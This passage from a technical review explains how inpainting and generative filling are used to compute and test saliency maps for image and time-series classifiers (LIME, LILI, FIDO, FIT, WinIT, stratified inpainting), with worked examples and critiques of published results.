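Here xᵣ is the content of region r, x₋ᵣ is the rest of the input, and p(xᵣ | x₋ᵣ) is the probability of each possible filling given the rest. In practice, one draws several fillings, runs the classifier on each completed input and averages the class scores. The region's importance is the original score minus this average.

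Scoring a single typical filling can give a different result from averaging the scores over all possible fillings. For example, suppose the model's score is min(1, x₁ + x₂), where x₂ = 0.5 and the missing x₁ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The two completed inputs score 0.5 and 1, so the average is 0.75, but filling x₁ with its mean of 0.5 gives a score of 1. Many inpainters return only one filling for each image and mask, so methods that use them only approximate the expected score.

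Making the filling fit the rest of the input also changes what the score measures. Suppose that a classifier computes f = x₁ and ignores x₂, and that in the data the two features are always equal, either both 0 or both 1, with the same probability. At the input (1, 1), the scores depend on the replacement:

| Replacement for the removed feature | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1 | 0 |
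| Random value from the data | 0.5 | 0 |
| Value that fits the other feature | 0 | 0 |

Zeros and random values can produce the input (0, 1), which never occurs in the data. Filling in the value of x₁ that fits x₂ avoids this, but it gives a score of 0 to the only feature the classifier uses, because x₁ can be inferred from x₂. A conditional score therefore measures what a region adds to the information in the rest of the input. This is useful for checking whether the remaining evidence would have been enough, but risky for finding shortcuts, because a watermark that the inpainter can restore from the rest of the picture would seem unimportant.

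### From small patches to whole regions

*Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions* (Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues, 2017) applied conditional filling to deep image classifiers. An earlier method by Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko drew each replacement from the feature's overall distribution, ignoring the rest of the input. Zintgraf and colleagues reasoned that a pixel depends mostly on its neighbours. They removed patches of 10 by 10 pixels and drew ten fillings for each from a multivariate normal distribution, conditioned on a surrounding border two pixels wide. The patches overlap, so a pixel's score is the average of the scores of all the patches that contain it.

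A patch's score, in bits, is log₂ of the odds of the class before the patch is removed minus log₂ of the odds afterwards. If removal lowers the probability from 0.8 to 0.5, the odds fall from 4 (0.8/0.2) to 1 (0.5/0.5), and the score is 2 bits. A negative score means that removing the patch made the class more likely.

These maps looked more concentrated on the object than maps made with patches from other photographs. Zintgraf and colleagues note that, with conditioning, a pixel has to be both relevant to the class and hard to predict from its neighbours to score highly. The method took 20 to 70 minutes per image, depending on the network. A patch of this size also leaves most of a large object in place.

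*Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation* (Chang, Creager and colleagues, 2018) introduced FIDO, a method that removes many scattered pixels at once. FIDO gives each pixel a probability of being kept, starting at 0.5. It draws random masks from these probabilities, inpaints the removed pixels and computes the class score. It then adjusts the probabilities to keep the score high with as few original pixels as possible. The final probabilities form the saliency map, which takes about a minute to compute for one image.

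The best inpainter tested was a generative adversarial network, in which a generator is trained against a second network that learns to distinguish its output from real images. On 1,971 photographs, filling removed regions with this inpainter left a smaller share of the highlighted pixels outside the box around the object than filling them with the mean colour, blur or noise. This is only indirect evidence that the saliency maps were better, because a classifier may actually use the background.

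FIDO can also run in reverse, looking for the smallest region whose removal lowers the class score. Chang and colleagues found that this produced more spurious highlights. They suspect this objective is too easy to satisfy, because many odd changes to an image can raise the score of one of the 999 other classes.

Agarwal and Nguyen chose to remove the object rather than keep it and remove everything else, because an inpainter given only the object has to generate the background from it. The inpainter, DeepFill, had not been trained for this, and in photographs of birds it put feathers and beaks in the surroundings. The objections to both versions of the search seem sound, so neither version is free of artefacts.

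### Adding an inpainter to existing methods

Agarwal and Nguyen took three masking methods and changed only the filling. The methods were a sliding square, LIME, and MP2, their simplified version of Meaningful Perturbation, which searches for a small area to blur. They call the inpainting versions SP-G, LIME-G and MP2-G. The table gives results for ImageNet photographs, with lower values better throughout:

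| Method | Localisation error, usual filling | Localisation error, inpainting | Deletion score, usual filling | Deletion score, inpainting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding square | 41.9% | 38.95% | 0.200 | 0.177 |
| LIME | 28.05% | 26.55% | 0.136 | 0.117 |
| MP2 | 24.4% | 24.03% | 0.153 | 0.131 |

Inpainting helped slightly every time. Even with inpainting, the sliding square located objects no better than a box around the whole photograph, which has a localisation error of about 39%. MP2-G beat FIDO (27.9% error), but so did MP2 with ordinary blurring, so the difference from FIDO must come almost entirely from the search procedure, not the filling. The deletion scores are somewhat stronger evidence because that test isn't tailored to inpainting, although it relies on out-of-distribution images.

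Agarwal and Nguyen then tested robustness to settings on 1,000 photographs, using the same three similarity measures as Bansal and colleagues. They varied the size of the sliding square (5 to 53 pixels), LIME's random seed, and the resolution of MP2's mask. Maps made with inpainting agreed better with each other in every comparison except the rank correlation for the sliding square, where the two versions tied.

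A convincing explanation for LIME's instability is that the classifier gives many greyed-out copies of an image a probability near zero for the class being explained, no matter which segments are missing. These copies contain almost no information about which segment matters, so the regression fits small differences that change with each new sample of copies. When segments of a dog photograph were inpainted instead, the probability mostly stayed high unless the eye was missing, and all five runs highlighted the eye.

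LIME-G was more stable than plain LIME for scenes, close-ups and tiny objects, but less stable for birds and medium-sized objects. Agarwal and Nguyen note that LIME-G did better on the kinds of images that DeepFill inpaints well.

### LILI

Lindl and colleagues combined LIME with a newer inpainter, LaMa, in a method they call LILI. LaMa is a fairly small network, with 27 million parameters, designed for large holes of irregular shape. It uses Fourier transforms, which let each layer draw on the whole width of the image. LILI keeps LIME's segments, weights and regression, and changes only the way it produces the altered copies:

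1. Before any sampling, LILI traces the outline of each segment and extends the segment's mask by m pixels around it.
2. For each copy, it picks a random set of segments to remove and merges their extended masks.
3. LaMa fills the merged area, using the rest of the image as context.

Step 1 extends the mask because a good inpainter can rebuild an object from the thin rim that LIME's segmentation often leaves outside the object's segment. In a photograph of three rose hips, LaMa rebuilt the hips from this rim, so the classifier stayed confident even though LIME had recorded the segment as missing. With the mask extended by 8 pixels, LaMa painted background instead, and the classifier's confidence dropped sharply.

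Lindl and colleagues also tried eight simple fillings on a picture of a sticking plaster, including black, the segment's mean colour and the mean colour of its neighbours. The plaster's segment ranked first with LILI, but not with any of the simple fillings. Simple fillings fail when the new colour is close to the old one, or when the object can still be recognised from its outline.

To measure realism, they used the Fréchet inception distance (FID). It takes the activations of an InceptionV3 network for two sets of images, fits a normal distribution to each set and computes the distance between the two distributions:

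FID = ‖μ − μ′‖² + tr(Σ + Σ′ − 2(ΣΣ′)^½)

The means are μ and μ′, the covariance matrices are Σ and Σ′, and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The score is 0 when the two distributions match. Lindl and colleagues compared 10,000 photographs with five altered copies of each. LILI's copies scored 6.7, LIME's 30.5 and LIME-G's 56.5.

Surprisingly, LIME-G had a worse FID score than flat patches of colour. LIME removes many irregular segments at once, which may be too hard for DeepFill to fill. FID also measures only whether the copies look real, not whether the feature is gone, so an inpainter that restored every photograph perfectly would score close to 0 without removing anything.

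For the quality of the maps, Lindl and colleagues used the saliency metric. It crops the image to the smallest rectangle that contains every region above a threshold, enlarges the crop and classifies it:

s = ln(max(a, 0.05)) − ln(p)

Here a is the fraction of the image that the crop covers, and p is the probability the classifier gives the class when it sees only the crop. A crop that covers 20% of the image and gets a probability of 0.9 scores −1.61 + 0.11 = −1.50. Lower scores are better, and each image is scored at the threshold that gives the lowest score.

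Over 100 photographs, the mean score was −1.625 for LIME and −1.816 for LILI with masks extended by 3 pixels. LILI scored −1.766 with no extension and −1.692 with 8 pixels, the setting that worked for the rose hips. LIME-G ranged from −1.637 to −1.744, depending on the extension. The middle half of LILI's scores for individual images spanned about 1.1, so the mean of 100 images is uncertain by roughly 0.08. LILI's advantage over LIME is probably real, but the best extension is uncertain. A wider mask removes an object more thoroughly but also removes more of its surroundings.

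The better maps took longer to compute. An explanation took about 12 seconds with LILI, 9 with LIME-G and 4 with LIME. Lindl and colleagues chose LaMa over diffusion models, which produce more realistic pictures but are much slower, because LIME needs many altered copies of the image for each explanation.

### Why more realistic filling was slightly less stable

Lindl and colleagues explained each of 100 photographs ten times, using the same segments but new random copies each time. They then computed Kendall's W for the ten most important segments. They extended the masks by 5 pixels for both inpainting methods.

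| Method | Mean Kendall's W | Standard deviation across images | Equivalent average rank correlation between two runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.889 | 0.080 | 0.88 |
| LILI | 0.852 | 0.109 | 0.84 |
| LIME-G | 0.723 | 0.184 | 0.69 |

They suggest that LIME has a small lead over LILI because a missing segment always has the same colour in plain LIME. In LILI, the segment's content depends on which other segments are missing, so removing it has a different effect from one copy of the image to another.

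Generated content can add sampling error to LIME's estimates. Suppose an object spans two segments. With flat colours, removing either segment lowers the class score from 1 to 0.5, and removing both lowers it to 0. A linear regression fits these values exactly, so every run gives each segment a coefficient of 0.5. An inpainter might instead redraw a removed segment whenever the other is visible. The score then stays at 1 until both are missing, as with min(1, x₁ + x₂). LIME's best fit still gives each segment 0.5 but is no longer exact, so the estimates vary with the copies drawn. With 1,000 equally weighted copies, the standard error is about 0.016 instead of zero.

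The other suggested reason is that extended masks overlap. Removing one segment also removes a strip of its neighbours, which makes the segments' effects harder to separate. Lindl and colleagues tested neither explanation. Repeating the runs without the extension would show how much the overlap contributes.

Some of the agreement between LIME runs may also come from an artefact. If a brown patch always makes the classifier less confident, every run will record the same drop. This would raise Kendall's W, even though the drop is weak evidence of the missing feature's importance.

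Agarwal and Nguyen found the opposite, that LIME-G was more stable than LIME. But their plain LIME filled every removed segment with the same grey, whereas Lindl and colleagues used each segment's mean colour, which keeps a coarse version of the picture. This makes the class score less likely to collapse to zero, the main cause of instability with grey. Agarwal and Nguyen also used only 500 copies per run and compared whole maps rather than the top ten segments. Whether inpainting makes LIME more stable therefore seems to depend on the fill it replaces.

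### Filling gaps in signals

Zeros and mean values can be as unrealistic in a signal as grey patches are in a photograph, but they are harder to notice in a plot. Values generated to fill a signal also have to follow the order of events. A model that monitors a patient updates its prediction with each new reading, so a value generated for the present should depend only on the past.

Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues (2020), in *What went wrong and when?*, built their method, FIT, for such models. For a set of sensors S at time t, the score is

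I(S, t) = KL(pₜ ‖ pₜ₋₁) − KL(pₜ ‖ p_S)

Here pₜ is the prediction with all readings up to time t, and pₜ₋₁ is the prediction just before the latest readings. For p_S, the method keeps the latest readings only from the sensors in S, and a recurrent network generates the other sensors' latest readings from these and from past readings. The method draws several fillings and averages the predictions. The Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is 0 when they are equal.

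For example, suppose a patient's predicted risk rises from 0.2 to 0.6 at time t, and the new blood pressure reading alone would have raised it to 0.5. The two divergences are 0.38 and 0.02, so blood pressure scores 0.36 and accounts for nearly all the change.

FIT compares predictions at the time of the reading, so it misses delayed effects. *Temporal Dependencies in Feature Importance for Time Series Prediction* (Leung, Rooke and colleagues, 2023) addressed this with WinIT. Because a sensor's next readings largely reveal a single removed reading, WinIT removes the sensor's readings from time a to a later time b and records the change in the prediction at b. It then subtracts the change caused by removing only the readings after a, which leaves the contribution of the reading at a. The final score averages this contribution over a window of prediction times.

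A recurrent network fills in the removed readings by forecasting them from the data before the gap. It does not use what the other sensors recorded after the gap began, even though those readings stay in the input, so the generated values can be inconsistent with them.

Leung and colleagues tested WinIT and FIT on artificial signals in which a spike changes the label two steps later. A score of 1 means that the method always ranks the right spike first. WinIT scored 0.996 and FIT 0.002. Without the delay, they scored 1.0 and 0.803. Both use a generator, so the gap must come mainly from WinIT's window. DeepLIFT, which uses no generator, scored 0.883 on the delayed spikes, so realistic filling doesn't help if a method measures the effect at the wrong time.

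When a classifier labels a complete recording, a gap can be filled using the signal after it as well as before it. Meng, Wagner and Triguero (2023), in *Explaining time series classifiers through meaningful perturbation and optimisation*, hid random stretches of training signals and trained a transformer to fill them in. A second network learned to distinguish the filled signals from real ones, which pushed the transformer to produce realistic signals. The method then searches for the smallest set of time steps whose replacement changes the predicted class.

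They also compared several networks for filling in the hidden values. The transformer reconstructed them best, but this made no significant difference to the final explanations. One reason may be that accurate reconstruction is not quite the right goal, since a generator that recovered the hidden values exactly would leave the signal unchanged, so no time step would seem to matter.

Meng, Wagner and Triguero (2024), in *SEGAL time series classification*, used a generator to make LIME more stable on signals with several channels. They argue that the altered copies LIME usually creates are out-of-distribution and far from the signal being explained. SEGAL generates more realistic copies and uses a weighting method that is easier to tune. Its explanations were more stable than LIME's on real datasets, and both changes may have contributed.

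### The generator as a second black box

Chanchal, Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Activation-Deactivation*, object that a generator adds "yet another black-box model" to the explanation. If an inpainter replaces a dog with grass, the "dog" score falls because the dog is gone, but if it paints in a cat, the cat also contributes to the fall. The saliency map doesn't show which fill was used, so a user has to look at the filled images.

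The content a generator produces also depends on its training data. LaMa was trained on photographs of places and of celebrities' faces, while the classifier in Lindl and colleagues' tests was trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes, many of them animals and objects. Agarwal and Nguyen avoided this mismatch by using an inpainter trained on the same dataset as each classifier. But an inpainter that has learned the same correlations as the classifier may restore the evidence that the method is meant to remove.

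*Counterfactual Generation with Knockoffs* (2021) criticises existing generators for "over-regularization", which presumably means their fillings are too smooth or typical. It keeps FIDO's search but fills the removed regions with knockoffs, artificial features that vary together as the real ones do but carry no extra information about the class.

The objection is a good reason to repeat an explanation with a different generator. Agarwal and Nguyen tried a later version of DeepFill and found little change in their overall results, though two versions of one model are not a demanding test. The objection is a weaker reason to return to grey patches, because a constant colour is also an assumption about what a region looks like without its original content, and often a worse assumption.

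### Switching off activations instead

Chanchal and colleagues' method, activation-deactivation, leaves the pixels unchanged and switches off the parts of the network that respond to the hidden region, so the region doesn't need to be filled. Their version for convolutional networks, ConvAD, carries the mask through the network along with the image.

After each convolution, ConvAD computes the visible fraction of the filter's window at each position. It keeps the activation if that fraction is above a threshold and sets it to zero otherwise. It then passes the updated mask to the next layer. Chanchal and colleagues set the threshold to 0 in their experiments, so ConvAD removes an activation only if its entire window was hidden. A 3 by 3 window with one visible position and eight hidden ones keeps its activation, which lets some hidden content leak through at the edges. When nothing is hidden,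 the network's output is provably the same as without ConvAD.

Chanchal and colleagues tested three networks on 150 images from each of three datasets, looking for a minimal set of pixels sufficient to keep the predicted class. In a photograph of an ibex, four constant fillings each led to a set that the network classified as "ibex" even though it contained no part of the animal. The set from ConvAD included part of it. When they pasted the sets onto plain coloured backgrounds, those from ConvAD kept their class more often, by 30–40% on average. On backgrounds from real photographs, only about 20% kept their class at the strictest confidence level.

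Zero is still a replacement value, but it replaces an activation instead of a pixel. Large blocks of zeros next to ordinary activations may differ as much from what the later layers received in training as a grey patch does from what the first layer received. The results suggest that zeroing activations does less harm than filling regions with constant colours. Chanchal and colleagues compared ConvAD with constant fillings and with LayerMask, another method that masks inside the network. They did not compare it with an inpainter such as LaMa, so it is unclear whether masking inside the network or inpainting gives better maps. ConvAD needs access to the network's internals and does not yet work on transformers.

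## Rebuilding the highlighted region to test an explanation

Lindl and colleagues use generated content to compute a saliency map, but it can also be used to test a finished one. The tester replaces the highlighted region with other plausible content and checks whether the classifier still predicts the same class. Thakur and Fischmeister (2020), in *A generalizable saliency map-based interpretation of model outcome*, turned to this idea because repeated runs of a saliency method can produce different maps. They show two maps for the class "broccoli", made from the same photograph, whose highlighted regions do not overlap.

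### Can two different maps both be right?

Both maps could be correct, though Thakur and Fischmeister call such maps contradictory. If either of two pieces of broccoli is enough for the classifier, its output on the image behaves like min(1, x₁ + x₂), where one feature can replace the other.

Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020), in *One Explanation is Not Enough*, measured how often separate parts of a photograph are each enough for a VGG network to classify it. They divided each of 50,000 photographs into 49 patches and searched for minimal sets of patches that kept at least 90% of the original class probability when everything else was blurred or blacked out. About 80% of the photographs had such a set with ten patches or fewer. Their most thorough search found two or more sets with no patch in common in about 18% of photographs. They also report an average of 1.87 such sets per photograph,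 but the percentages imply an average of about 1.2. Even the lower figure means that non-overlapping maps can both be right for a sizeable minority of images.

Looking for several regions can also expose a mistake. In *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and Kroening, 2023), a ResNet50 labels a photograph of a tennis player "racket". Two small regions that include part of the racket are each enough to produce this label, with a confidence of about 0.23. A piece of the player's shorts is also enough, with a confidence of 0.25.

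A region is sufficient if the classifier gives the same answer when it is given only that region, and necessary if the answer changes when the region is removed. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (2025) computes both kinds of region and finds that their pattern differs between models. Each broccoli region could be sufficient without being necessary, and replacing a highlighted region tests only whether it is necessary.

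### How Thakur and Fischmeister compute the map

Thakur and Fischmeister adapted RISE to need fewer runs of the classifier, about 1,000 instead of 5,000. RISE averages over independent random masks, whereas their method keeps updating a single mask:

1. Start with a small grid, such as 8 by 8 cells, and make a random set of cells visible.
2. Enlarge the grid smoothly to the size of the image, multiply the two, and compute the class probability p.
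3. Keep a random share p of the visible cells and reveal a random share 1 − p of the hidden ones.
4. Multiply the weight of every visible cell by p, and set hidden cells to zero.
5. Add η · ΔV · Δp to the weights. Here ΔV is the change in the mask's roughness since the last round, Δp is the change in the class probability, and η is a step size.
6. Repeat from step 2, and use the final mask as the saliency map.

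Suppose 32 of 64 cells are visible. If p is 0.9, the method keeps about 29 of them and reveals 3 others. If p is 0.2, it keeps only about 6 and reveals 26. The better a mask preserves the class, the less the method changes it. Step 3 also moves the number of visible cells towards half the grid, whatever the image shows, so the size of the visible area does not reliably indicate how much of the image the classifier needs.

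The published steps don't quite work as written. A hidden cell has a weight of zero, so multiplying it by p in step 4 leaves the cell hidden. Thakur and Fischmeister describe step 5 as a penalty that is largest when the class probability barely changes, but the formula gives a value close to zero in that case. Their program presumably differs from the description.

They compared the maps with those from RISE on the insertion and deletion tests, using photographs from ImageNet and COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. The scores are areas under the curve, in per cent. Higher is better for insertion and lower is better for deletion.

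| Network and images | Insertion, new method | Insertion, RISE | Deletion, new method | Deletion, RISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, COCO | 75.53 | 73.71 | 1.80 | 4.14 |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 63.16 | 60.32 | 11.48 | 13.04 |
| VGG16, COCO | 64.64 | 62.88 | 4.49 | 5.00 |
| VGG16, ImageNet | 58.72 | 59.47 | 12.23 | 12.66 |
| InceptionV3, COCO | 66.25 | 65.87 | 5.88 | 5.00 |
| InceptionV3, ImageNet | 67.43 | 65.12 | 6.34 | 10.25 |

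The new method did better than RISE in ten of the twelve comparisons, mostly by small margins. The exceptions were insertion for VGG16 with ImageNet and deletion for InceptionV3 with COCO. RISE also matched object outlines better for VGG16, with an overlap of 81.1% against 78.0%, but worse for the other two networks.

Thakur and Fischmeister conclude that their method outperforms the others on every network and dataset, but their results contradict this. Guided backpropagation had a lower (better) deletion score in four of the six rows. This is weak evidence for guided backpropagation, because its maps hardly depend on the class, but it shows that a method can get a good deletion score without giving a good explanation.

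The comparison also doesn't show whether the new method solves the original problem. The method starts from a random mask and makes random choices in every round, so it too could highlight one piece of broccoli in one run and another in the next. Thakur and Fischmeister report how much its test scores vary, but not how well its maps agree between runs.

### How they rebuild the region

Their answer to inconsistent maps is to look for other content that could stand in the highlighted region without changing the predicted class. They draw a box around the region and fill it using a generative adversarial network. The generator, G, turns a list of random numbers, called a latent code, into an image. It doesn't take a damaged photograph as input, so the method searches for a code z whose image resembles the photograph outside the box. In slightly simplified notation, the search minimises

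L(z) = ‖W ⊙ (I − G(z))‖² − D(G(z))

The first term, the context loss, compares the photograph I with the generated image. Its weights W exclude the box and are largest just outside it, where the pixels are most informative about what is missing. The second term, the realism loss, uses D, the network that the generator trained against. D(G(z)) is D's confidence that the generated image is real. Without this term, the search could find an image that matches the surroundings but has nonsense in the box.

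If z′ is the best code found, the composite image is

I_rec = (1 − B) ⊙ I + B ⊙ G(z′)

where B is 1 inside the box and 0 outside it. The composite therefore keeps the photograph outside the box and takes everything inside from the generated image. Starting the search from different random codes gives different fills. Thakur and Fischmeister classify each composite and count it as an "alternative explanation" only if the predicted class stays the same.

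The search comes from *Semantic Image Inpainting with Deep Generative Models* by Yeh, Chen and colleagues (2016), who ran it for 1,500 steps per image. The generated pixels could have the right content but the wrong brightness, which left a visible seam, so they added a blending step that keeps the fill's details but shifts its colours to match the surroundings. Thakur and Fischmeister's composite formula has no such step, so a seam could affect the class score. Yeh, Chen and colleagues tested the search only on faces, house numbers and cars. ImageNet photographs are far more varied, which makes a convincing fill harder to find.

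### The lynx test

The detailed test uses one photograph of a lynx against a background of similar colour and pattern. ResNet50 gives "lynx" a probability of 62.15%. Thakur and Fischmeister trained their generative network on 40,000 ImageNet photographs, reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, and produced 64 composites, each from a different random noise vector. They then enlarged the composites to the classifier's input size of 224 by 224, which made them visibly pixelated. Enlarging an unaltered 64 by 64 photograph in the same way would have shown how much the loss of detail alone changes the class score.

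The main result is unclear. The abstract gives a classification accuracy of 89% for reconstructed images, while the results section gives an average accuracy of 64% for the composites correctly classified as "lynx". The accuracy for correctly classified images would be 100% by definition, so the 64% is probably their average class probability. The paper also uses "accuracy" this way for the original photograph. The 89% could be the share of composites that kept the class, which would be 57 of 64.

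If the 89% is a share of 64 images, its 95% confidence interval is roughly 79% to 95%. This interval covers only random variation in the noise vectors for one photograph, and the share could be very different for another. On a poster with nearly the same title, Thakur and Fischmeister report a standard deviation of 0.2% for the 89%. That is hard to reconcile with a share of 64 images, which would typically vary by about 4 percentage points from one batch to the next. The paper reports a similar trend for other photographs but gives no figures.

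Most of the correctly classified composites had a black blob near the mouth and nose, and Thakur and Fischmeister conclude that this area is essential for recognising a lynx. However, they examined only the correctly classified composites. The generator may have drawn the blob in every composite, in which case the misclassified ones would have it too. Comparing the two groups would have tested the conclusion.

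They also computed a t-score for the difference between the original pixel values in the box and the generated ones, and took high scores as proof that the fills were real variations. With thousands of pixels, a trivial difference can give a high t-score. If both sets contained 10,000 independent values, a difference in their means of only 5% of a standard deviation would give a t-score of about 3.5. The score also ignores how the pixels are arranged, so comparing a face with a scrambled copy of itself would give a t-score of zero.

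Finally, Thakur and Fischmeister shrank the box in steps to half its original size. As the box got smaller, more composites kept the class and the search matched the photograph more closely. They attribute this to the extra context around a smaller gap. But a smaller box also leaves more of the original lynx in the picture, so even a plain grey fill would probably have kept the class more often. Repeating the test with grey boxes of the same sizes would show how much the generator contributes.

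### What an unchanged class can mean

A composite can keep its class because the prediction didn't need the region that the saliency map highlighted. For example, the lynx's body may be enough for the classifier, whatever is in the box.

The predicted class can also stay the same because the generator restored the evidence, as happened with Agarwal and Nguyen's freight car. If the generator replaced a lynx's face with another lynx face, the test could fail to reveal that the original face was essential to the prediction.

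Third, the classifier may rely on the region but not on the detail that changed. If the new face has the same shape but different colours, an unchanged class suggests that shape matters more than colour. This is closest to what Thakur and Fischmeister mean by an alternative explanation, but it requires knowing exactly what changed.

These possibilities make a high success rate hard to interpret. If the fills contain no trace of a lynx, a higher success rate weakens the case that the map shows what the classifier relies on. If they contain a convincing lynx face, an 89% success rate mainly shows that the generator works. The test also had no control region. If rebuilding a random box of the same size had preserved the class equally often, the 89% rate would not be evidence about the highlighted region in particular.

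Failed fills can be as informative as successful ones. *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (Aghakishiyeva, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) counts every attempt in its test of a network that detects harbour seals in drone photographs. The researchers used Stable Diffusion, a generator guided by a written description, to replace the seals in 44 photographs. When they filled the gaps with ice or water, the detector found no seal in 36 of the photographs. When they asked for boats, 24 of the 44 edits contained no boat. The detector still reported a seal in 10 of the 20 edits with a plausible boat.

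Keeping only the edits that removed the detection would have hidden the detector's confusion of boats with seals. Two similar-looking fills also gave opposite results, one with no detection and one with a confidence of 0.45, so a single fill per region is not enough.

### Inpainting towards the second-ranked class

Cohen, Chefer and Wolf (2025), in *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods*, test a map by trying to change the class. If the map has found the evidence for the predicted class, replacing that evidence with signs of the runner-up should make the runner-up win. Their procedure, stratified inpainting, works as follows:

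1. Compute the saliency map for the predicted class and reduce it to patches of 16 by 16 pixels.
2. Remove the highest-scored 10% of patches.
3. Fill the gaps with Stable Diffusion, using the name of the second-ranked class as the written prompt.
4. Classify the result. If the second-ranked class is now first, the map earns a weight w between 0 and 1. Otherwise it earns 0.
5. Repeat with larger shares of the image, up to 50%, and average the scores for each share over many images.

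A change to any other class adds nothing to the score. This excludes cases where the fill merely confuses the classifier, such as the "jigsaw puzzle" labels that deleted pixels often produce. The test removes at most 50% because with a larger gap the generator often adds a second object.

The weight checks whether the new content caused the change:

w = |T′ ∩ (T ∪ M)| / |T′|

M is the set of rebuilt patches, and T and T′ are the sets of top-scored patches for the second-ranked class before and after the rebuilding. The weight w is the fraction of patches in T′ that are also in M or T. It is high if the evidence for that class after the rebuilding lies mostly in the rebuilt area or in patches that already scored highly for it. For example, if T′ contains 40 patches and 30 of them are in M or T, then w is 0.75.

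The weight w is a weak check when the rebuilt area is large. If the three sets were unrelated, w would average 0.19 when each covers 10% of the image and 0.75 when each covers half. The weight also depends on maps from the method being tested, so it can favor a method whose maps never change. A method that highlighted the same patches for every image and class would always get a weight of 1 when the class changed.

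Unlike Thakur and Fischmeister, Cohen and colleagues included a random control. They ran the procedure on maps with random scores and measured how far the average score of the real saliency methods was from the random one, after rescaling the scores to run from 0 to 1:

| How the test replaces pixels | ResNet-50 | VGG | AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| Blur | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
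| Mean colour | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Stratified inpainting | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.69 |

Inpainting was the best way to separate real saliency maps from random ones for all three convolutional networks. For a vision transformer, it scored 0.57, about the same as blurring or filling with the mean colour.

However, the random maps may have been too easy to beat. Their top patches are scattered over the image. Cohen and colleagues note that Stable Diffusion has trouble filling scattered single pixels, and it probably also has trouble drawing an object in scattered patches. A compact region in the wrong place would be a fairer control.

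When a rebuilt region changes the predicted class, the change can reflect what the generator added more than what it removed. In *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint*, Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and colleagues (2024) filled regions with content steered by the classifier's own gradient towards a chosen class. Irregular regions covering 10–20% of the image, chosen without a saliency map, produced that class in 87.6% to 96.9% of images, depending on the pair of classes. The rate for zebras and sorrel horses was 87.6%, compared with 86.0% to 98.4% for regions from 11 saliency methods. A gradient steers the fill more directly than a written prompt, so Cohen and colleagues' fills may be less able to change the class.

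The same concern applies to the ranking of saliency methods. For convolutional networks, SmoothGrad ranks first under deletion, blurring and mean-colour replacement, but Grad-CAM or FullGrad, another gradient method, does better under stratified inpainting. Cohen and colleagues suggest that SmoothGrad's scattered maps do well on the older tests because scattered gaps push images out of distribution. This is plausible, but their own test uses coarse patches, which suit Grad-CAM's coarse maps.

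Twenty-two people also chose between two methods' maps for images on which stratified inpainting and an older test disagreed about which method was better. Across 656 responses, they overwhelmingly chose the map from the method that ranked higher under stratified inpainting. This is good evidence that those maps look sensible, but not that they are faithful to the classifier. If a classifier recognised boats by the water around them, people would probably reject a map that correctly highlighted the water.

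The generator limits which images the test can use. To find out which classes Stable Diffusion can draw, Cohen and colleagues generated 20 images for every class and kept a class if the classifier recognised at least half of them. Of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, 661 passed for ResNet and VGG and 704 for the vision transformer. An image qualifies only if the classifier's second-ranked class for it passed, so the results may not hold for finely divided classes such as similar breeds or species.

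Stable Diffusion also has the training-data mismatch that affects LaMa. Sobieski and colleagues point out that it was trained on about 5 billion images and an ImageNet classifier on about 1 million, so the fill may contain details absent from the classifier's training data. For some classifiers, no generator is suitable. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) studies a network that recognises AI-generated images. Because a generated fill would add the traces this network detects, the paper replaces regions with real pixels from a matching photograph.

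### A test that combines both approaches

Thakur and Fischmeister's use of many fills per image complements Cohen and colleagues' random control and specific target class. A test could combine them as follows:

1. Choose the highlighted region before generating any fills, and choose control regions of the same size and shape.
2. Rebuild each region many times without steering the content towards any class. Record the class score every time, including failures.
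3. Have people, or a second classifier, check whether each fill looks realistic and whether it contains the original object.
4. Rebuild the same regions towards the second-ranked class, and compare how often the prediction follows.
5. Keep the highlighted region and rebuild everything else.

The position of the control regions matters because photographers tend to put the subject in the middle. A control box in a corner would make almost any map look good by comparison. Taking the control box from the saliency map of a different photograph would give it a typical size, shape and position.

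For step 2, Burns, Thomason and Tansey (2019), in *Interpreting Black Box Models via Hypothesis Testing*, provide a suitable statistic. They replace a region K times and compute

p-value = (1 + number of fills that score at least as high as the original) / (K + 1)

A small value means that the original content supported the class more than plausible replacements do. With 64 fills, the smallest possible value is 1/65, or about 0.015. The lynx composites that kept their class apparently had an average probability of 64%, slightly above the original's 62%, so the lynx test would probably not have produced a small value. Testing many regions also requires a correction for chance findings. Burns and colleagues correct for them by limiting the expected share of findings that are false.

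Experiments by Burns and colleagues also show why the fills need checking. In a photograph of an airship, replacing the airship lowered the class probability from 0.970 to 0.052, as expected. Replacing a patch of empty sky lowered it to 0.811, and their faster test, which uses one fill per region, marked the sky as important. The fill was unrealistic. When they shifted their boxes by one pixel in each direction, the sets of boxes marked as important had an average overlap of only 0.749 (shared boxes divided by all boxes in either set). The test should therefore include small shifts of the box.

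Taken together, steps 2 and 3 separate most of the explanations for an unchanged class:

| Class after rebuilding the highlighted region | Class after rebuilding a control region | Original object visible in the highlighted region's fills | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usually changes | Usually stays | No | The region was necessary |
| Usually stays | Usually stays | No | The rest of the image was enough |
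| Usually stays | Usually stays | Yes | Undecided, because the generator restored the object |
| Usually changes | Usually changes | No | The fills may be disrupting the classifier |

In the third case, a tester could ask the generator for content without the object. If the restored object differs from the original in only one detail, such as colour, the result also suggests that the classifier doesn't depend on that detail.

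Step 5 tests whether the highlighted region is sufficient. Aghakishiyeva and colleagues did this by placing each of the 44 sets of seals on 15 generated backgrounds. The detector missed the seals in only 42 of the 660 composites, which is good evidence that it relies on the animals and not the setting.

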